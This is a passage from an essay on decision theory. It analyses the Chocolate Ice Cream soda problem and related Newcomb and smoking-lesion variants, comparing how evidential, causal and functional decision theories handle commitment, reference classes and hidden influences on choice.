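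Under random assignment, such a record could arise only by luck. Half of the subjects who commit to vanilla should receive each soda. Among twenty committed subjects, the chance that at least eighteen would get the soda matching their flavour is about one in 5,000, and in a large study it is negligible. A long record of 90% matches would therefore be good evidence that the assignment was not random. Perhaps the experimenters were reading people's resolutions and choosing sodas to match, in which case CDT and TDT agents would also commit to chocolate. Or perhaps some earlier influence shaped both the resolutions and the sodas, which would make this another Solomon's Problem, with a hidden cause that precedes the commitment.

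The other half of the objection still holds. Subjects who chose under a soda's influence are a poor guide to someone who commits before drinking, and pallas is right that the two decisions carry different evidence. But this repeats the EDT agent's excuse about news, and it does not help Elan, who looks ahead and wants to be a vanilla-eater.

### Committing and choosing

A commitment must be more than a plan to have this effect. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two natural ways to extend EDT to a series of choices. The agent can treat either its next act or its whole policy as evidence. Suppose a subject treats her whole policy as evidence and thinks that a soda could still upset her plans. Even before drinking, she regards "I will end up eating vanilla" as evidence that she will get the Vanilla Soda, so she plans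 to eat chocolate and later does. Vanilla looks better to her only if she makes a resolution that the soda cannot disturb.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, argues that intending an act neither binds your later self to it nor obliges that self to follow through. He draws on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats your present and later selves as separate decision-makers, each of which should decide on the evidence it has. If their decisions together lose money, neither has necessarily reasoned badly. On this view, the subject may choose chocolate ice cream regardless of what she wanted an hour earlier. The defence fits the soda problem less well than DiGiovanni's main example, a Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes, where the later self can see what the earlier one could not. The soda subject has learned only that she has drunk a soda, which she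 already knew she would do.

Schwarz draws the line between binding and choosing more sharply. People who have bound themselves to take one box are carrying out a plan when they reach the boxes, and Schwarz holds that nobody could rationally decide on one box at that point. This suggests reading TDT and FDT only as theories of what to commit to. Anyone who wants the benefits of these theories can resolve now to do whatever it would have been best to commit to in advance. An EDT agent who makes this resolution before the study will eat vanilla. One who first considers it after drinking will want an exception for ice cream, because adopting the resolution in full would be evidence of having drunk the Vanilla Soda.

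If commitment is a separate matter, perhaps the losses of agents who cannot commit should not count against EDT. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne have defended standard decision theory in this way. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls this idea the Binding Principle, which holds that a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He applies it to a case in which you bet on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. An EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It can expect to lose $7 in total, whereas it could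 have expected to gain $7 if it had bound itself beforehand to bet on the Yankees.

The Binding Principle would also excuse EDT in the soda study, but only if the subject hears the rules before she drinks. If she hears them afterwards, the power to bind herself comes too late and she still eats chocolate. Meacham, who rejects the principle, describes a similar problem for CDT, in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born.

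In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein also think that paying to control your later choices is a lesser failing. Their example is a version of Newcomb's Problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless you pay them $1. An EDT agent pays because it knows that it would take both boxes after seeing inside, and that the predictor would have foreseen this. Paying at least changes its later decision, since an EDT agent that hasn't seen inside takes only the opaque box.

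Another case, Torture, is far more damaging to EDT. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. Paying doesn't affect the coin, but people who pay see extra red lights that carry no information about the coin, so each red light they see is slightly weaker evidence of torture. In one version of the case, paying lowers the probability John assigns to torture from 90% to about 87%. An EDT agent therefore pays, while CDT and FDT agents do not.

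On this comparison, the EDT agent's willingness to buy a commitment to vanilla is less serious than its eating chocolate, since the commitment gains it $1,000 that it would otherwise lose. Eating chocolate is closer to what John does, because the subject gives up $1,000 for good news about a soda she has already drunk.

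## Cases that change what the subjects know or what the soda does

### A stronger correlation

People who would eat chocolate can still reply that chocolate-eaters leave the study much richer. In *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, pallas develops this reply by changing how reliably the sodas work. The percentage in the table is the share of subjects whose ice cream matches their soda.

| Match | Average for chocolate | Average for vanilla |
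|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99.9999% | $999,999 | $1,001 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

At 50% the sodas are so dilute that they have no effect, and EDT and CDT both choose vanilla. EDT switches to chocolate above 50.05%. CDT chooses vanilla in every row, including the last, where every chocolate-eater gets a million and no vanilla-eater does. pallas expects some causal theorists to switch to chocolate at 100%, and asks them why a tiny chance of a mismatch should make them choose vanilla again.

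pallas also adds up the winnings over a million rounds. At 99.9999%, an agent who always eats chocolate is supposed to collect about $1 trillion, and one who always eats vanilla about $1 billion. But if the sodas are random, someone who ate vanilla in every round would still drink the Chocolate Soda in about half of them. She would collect about $501 billion, compared with $500 billion for someone who always ate chocolate. Both would match their soda only half the time, so the 99.9999% figure can only describe people whose choices vary with what they drank.

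Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that wealth is a sign of good decisions only among people who had the same opportunities. In a case called Bluecomb, an observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box for anyone who looks blue-eyed. Every month, Blue takes only the opaque box and green-eyed Green takes both. Blue becomes far richer, despite leaving $1,000 behind each time. Even an EDT agent would take both boxes here, because it knows the colour of its own eyes, whereas a soda subject does not know what she drank. But the chocolate-eaters' wealth has the same kind of explanation as Blue's, since most of them had drunk the Chocolate Soda.

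Wells extends this argument to Newcomb's Problem, where the predictor might scan brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. Anyone who takes one box and eats vanilla needs a reason to treat the two cases differently. Greene (2018) offers one in *Success-First Decision Theories* by treating decision problems as experiments. If the experimenter sets people's acts and holds fixed everything those acts don't cause, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead gives people different decision theories and lets the predictor respond, those whose theory recommends one box usually get the million. Greene prefers the second experiment, which compares theories, because he finds it odd to regard rationality as a handicap.

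In the smoking lesion, both experiments favour smoking, since neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion. Likewise, an experimenter who assigned theories at random in the soda study would find that subjects with a vanilla-choosing theory averaged $1,000 more. Chocolate does better only in a study that simply records what people picked and what they earned. Greene acknowledges that an evidential theorist may prefer such a study, so the comparison will not persuade someone who already thinks correlation is enough.

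Wells also describes a game in which everyone has the same opportunities and EDT agents end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which brings no extra benefit. A predictor has forecast which you will do and controls a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects you to take it for free, and off if the box contains the bill and the predictor expects you to buy it. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. You can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

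Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, buying the box proves it contains the cheque, so buying is worth $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, buying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. An EDT agent would therefore buy the box either way. Before looking, it knows this would waste $3,000, so it pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free. It loses $1,000 a round on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000. An EDT agent that could bind itself would do equally well, but Wells points out that the CDT agent succeeds without that ability.

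### Subjects who did not know the rules

The 90% record is a guide to your own case only if the earlier subjects were relevantly like you. If they had no idea that the sodas had anything to do with ice cream, they were just following their desires, and they belong to a different reference class from someone weighing up a million dollars. pallas agrees that EDT should then choose vanilla. But if the earlier subjects knew the rules, and some of them reasoned as you are reasoning now, pallas thinks the record applies to you and EDT should choose chocolate. Subjects who had heard only rumours would fall somewhere in between. Yudkowsky describes a clinical trial in which you are one of many participants, so pallas assumes that the others knew what you know.

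A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that if 90% of subjects matched their soda, most of them cannot have chosen by a decision theory they already held, whatever they knew about the rules. The algorithm assigns the sodas at random, so subjects who chose that way would match only half the time.

Suppose, for example, that the soda determines the choice of 80% of subjects, while the other 20% choose independently and split evenly between the flavours. Half of the independent choosers match their soda by luck, so 80% + 10% = 90% of all subjects match. Someone who knows that she is an independent chooser has a 50% chance of having drunk each soda, whatever she eats, so under EDT she should eat vanilla.

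But she has to be very sure that she is choosing independently. If she thinks there is a probability *q* that the soda settled her choice, her chance of matching is 0.5 + *q*/2, which exceeds EDT's threshold of 50.05% once *q* is above 0.001. Even if she is 99% sure of her independence, chocolate is worth $505,000 to her and vanilla only $496,000. A stronger record also leaves room for fewer independent choosers, only two subjects in a million at 99.9999%.

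The statistician Radford Neal discusses a similar difficulty in *When to take one box, when to take two*. In one of his examples, a predictor sorts people into categories and is right 70% of the time. A participant knows that she has a trait which only 20% of people share and which the predictor ignores. If she has no idea how the trait affects people's choices, she should be about 56% confident that the prediction about her is right. Knowing about the trait therefore lowers her confidence in the prediction, but not enough to change EDT's advice.

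Another commenter suggests using EDT agents as the reference class. If EDT recommends chocolate, all of them eat it, though only half drank the Chocolate Soda. Eating chocolate is therefore no evidence that an EDT agent drank the Chocolate Soda, and the agent might as well eat vanilla for the $1,000. The argument does not apply to Newcomb's Problem, because a predictor who foresees that all EDT agents will take one box fills the box for all of them.

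This leaves open what eating vanilla would indicate. If every EDT agent eats chocolate, the most likely explanation for one eating vanilla might be that the Vanilla Soda had overridden its reasoning. Eating vanilla would then be bad news after all. The commenter's conclusion follows only if the agent is sure that the soda could not override its reasoning.

Where the argument succeeds, EDT and CDT both recommend vanilla, so the case no longer separates them. Neal makes a similar complaint about a case from the philosopher John Pollock, in which a predictor reads a gene that inclines people towards one box or two only until they have fully worked out the problem. Pollock says that if the two versions of the gene are equally common, well-informed two-boxers will average $501,000, which is also the average for subjects who eat vanilla regardless of what they drank. Neal objects that people who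 can expect that much from taking both boxes are not facing Newcomb's Problem.

### A desire you can notice

If people could feel the cravings, and the sodas affected their choices only through those cravings, the tickle defence would apply and EDT would recommend vanilla. pallas objects that this defence changes the problem, because a gene that makes you want gum is different from a gene that makes you choose it. Neal agrees with the philosopher Arif Ahmed that someone who can feel the tickle is not in a real smoking-lesion case. He also suspects that people first judge by causal intuition that smoking is fine, then use the tickle defence to try to remove causation from their reasoning.

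A subconscious desire blocks this defence, but it is less clear that it blocks Eells's extended version, which relies on the agent's own tentative decision. A subject who cannot feel the desire the soda causes can still notice that she is leaning towards chocolate. She becomes more confident that she drank the Chocolate Soda, sees that vanilla would still add $1,000, and begins to lean towards vanilla. She might treat this new inclination as evidence that she drank the Vanilla Soda, or she might attribute it to having compared the payoffs. Either way, vanilla still adds $1,000, so she has no reason to switch back, provided that her final choice would give her no evidence about the soda beyond what she already has from her latest inclination.

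The story does not seem to meet that condition. A subject can infer the desire only from the ice cream she finds herself picking, which suggests that the soda can still act after her last tentative decision. If so, a subject who leans towards vanilla doesn't yet know whether she will pick it, and EDT may still favour chocolate. But if the soda takes over after she has finished deliberating, she has little left to decide.

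Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a wider effort to bring EDT closer to causal intuitions, and the extended defence is part of that effort. The defence also leads the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, which is no objection for an evidential theorist who, like Eells, accepts that answer.

Another comment on pallas's essay poses a dilemma about the hidden desire. If the soda works by changing an EDT agent's preferences, the agent can observe those preferences and the tickle defence applies. If it works by changing whether the agent follows EDT at all, the question of what EDT recommends no longer has a clear meaning.

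### A soda that changes your decision theory

pallas defends the second possibility. Perhaps the Chocolate Soda makes evidential reasoning seem compelling, and the Vanilla Soda does the same for causal reasoning. Every subject could then know the rules and think carefully about them, and the record would still hold. pallas adds that you need not be convinced that the sodas work this way, because a low probability only weakens the argument in proportion. With a million dollars on one side and a thousand on the other, it can be very low. By the earlier calculation, a chance of just over one in a thousand is enough for EDT to recommend chocolate.

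An online commenter imagined a chewing-gum gene with this kind of power. Even after the research becomes famous, nobody can persuade a non-carrier to chew gum. Every decision theorist who publishes an argument for chewing turns out to be a carrier. People who test negative still refuse gum and give absurd reasons. The commenter thought trying to escape such a gene would be as futile as trying to trick Newcomb's predictor.

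pallas's A,B-Game makes the link perfect. You must press one of two buttons. According to a predictor who is never wrong, everyone who presses A carries a gene that gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and everyone who presses B carries a gene that causes death from cancer at about 40. pallas would press A, and argues that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's Problem should do the same because the two problems differ only in their labels.

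One reply is that the right choice depends on why the predictor is never wrong. It might offer the game only to people whose decision theory already matches their genes, in which case pressing A shows that someone has the good gene but doesn't cause them to have it. It might interfere with people's choices, so that carriers of the bad gene press B whatever they had decided to do. Or it might alter people's genes to match the button they are going to press. Being disposed to press A helps people live longer only in this last case.

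Another commenter proposes a similar repair, in which the predictor edits people's DNA before birth. A TDT agent would press A in that version, for the same reason that it takes one box. EDT recommends A however the predictor works, because the correlation is the same. The soda study most resembles the version in which the predictor interferes with people's choices, since the sodas influence the choices and not the other way around.

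pallas accepts one limit on the argument. Suppose that most carriers of the good gene press A without thinking, and that the only people who press A because of evidential reasoning carry the bad gene. Anyone who reasons her way to A has then learned that she has the bad gene. An EDT agent therefore needs to know why people pressed each button as well as which one they pressed.

Ahmed objects that a lesion that acts through decision theories should also influence people who don't know of the correlation. Neal answers with a story in which everyone knows of it and everyone wants to smoke. In the story, interviews find no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers, and a randomized trial has shown that smoking does not cause cancer. The only explanation left for the correlation is that the lesion affects which decision rule people use. Eells had argued that no such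 cause could change the rule a rational person follows. Neal replies that many people evidently follow a mistaken rule, since the dispute over Newcomb's Problem has lasted for decades.

Neal would still smoke. He imagines noticing that people who seem rational to him get cancer more often than people who seem irrational, and he doubts that acting irrationally would protect anyone. He also thinks an EDT agent would pay for a test that reveals whether it has the lesion, then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. Ahmed defends EDT against a similar objection about Newcomb's Problem. He argues that the agent's act is a symptom of the hidden cause before the test but not afterwards, so the agent can reasonably treat the two situations differently. This explains why the agent changes its mind, but the agent still pays for information when it could have smoked without it.

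People can often notice which theory they find convincing, although Neal says that a lesion of this kind produces no tickle before the decision. Suppose the Chocolate Soda turns all its drinkers into EDT agents and the Vanilla Soda turns all its drinkers into CDT agents. An EDT agent who knew this, and knew which theory it followed, would be certain of the million before choosing. Eating vanilla could not be evidence against having the million, so EDT would recommend it. The CDT agents would eat vanilla too, and the correlation would disappear. The 90% record can hold only if most subjects cannot tell which theory they follow until they see which ice cream they have picked.
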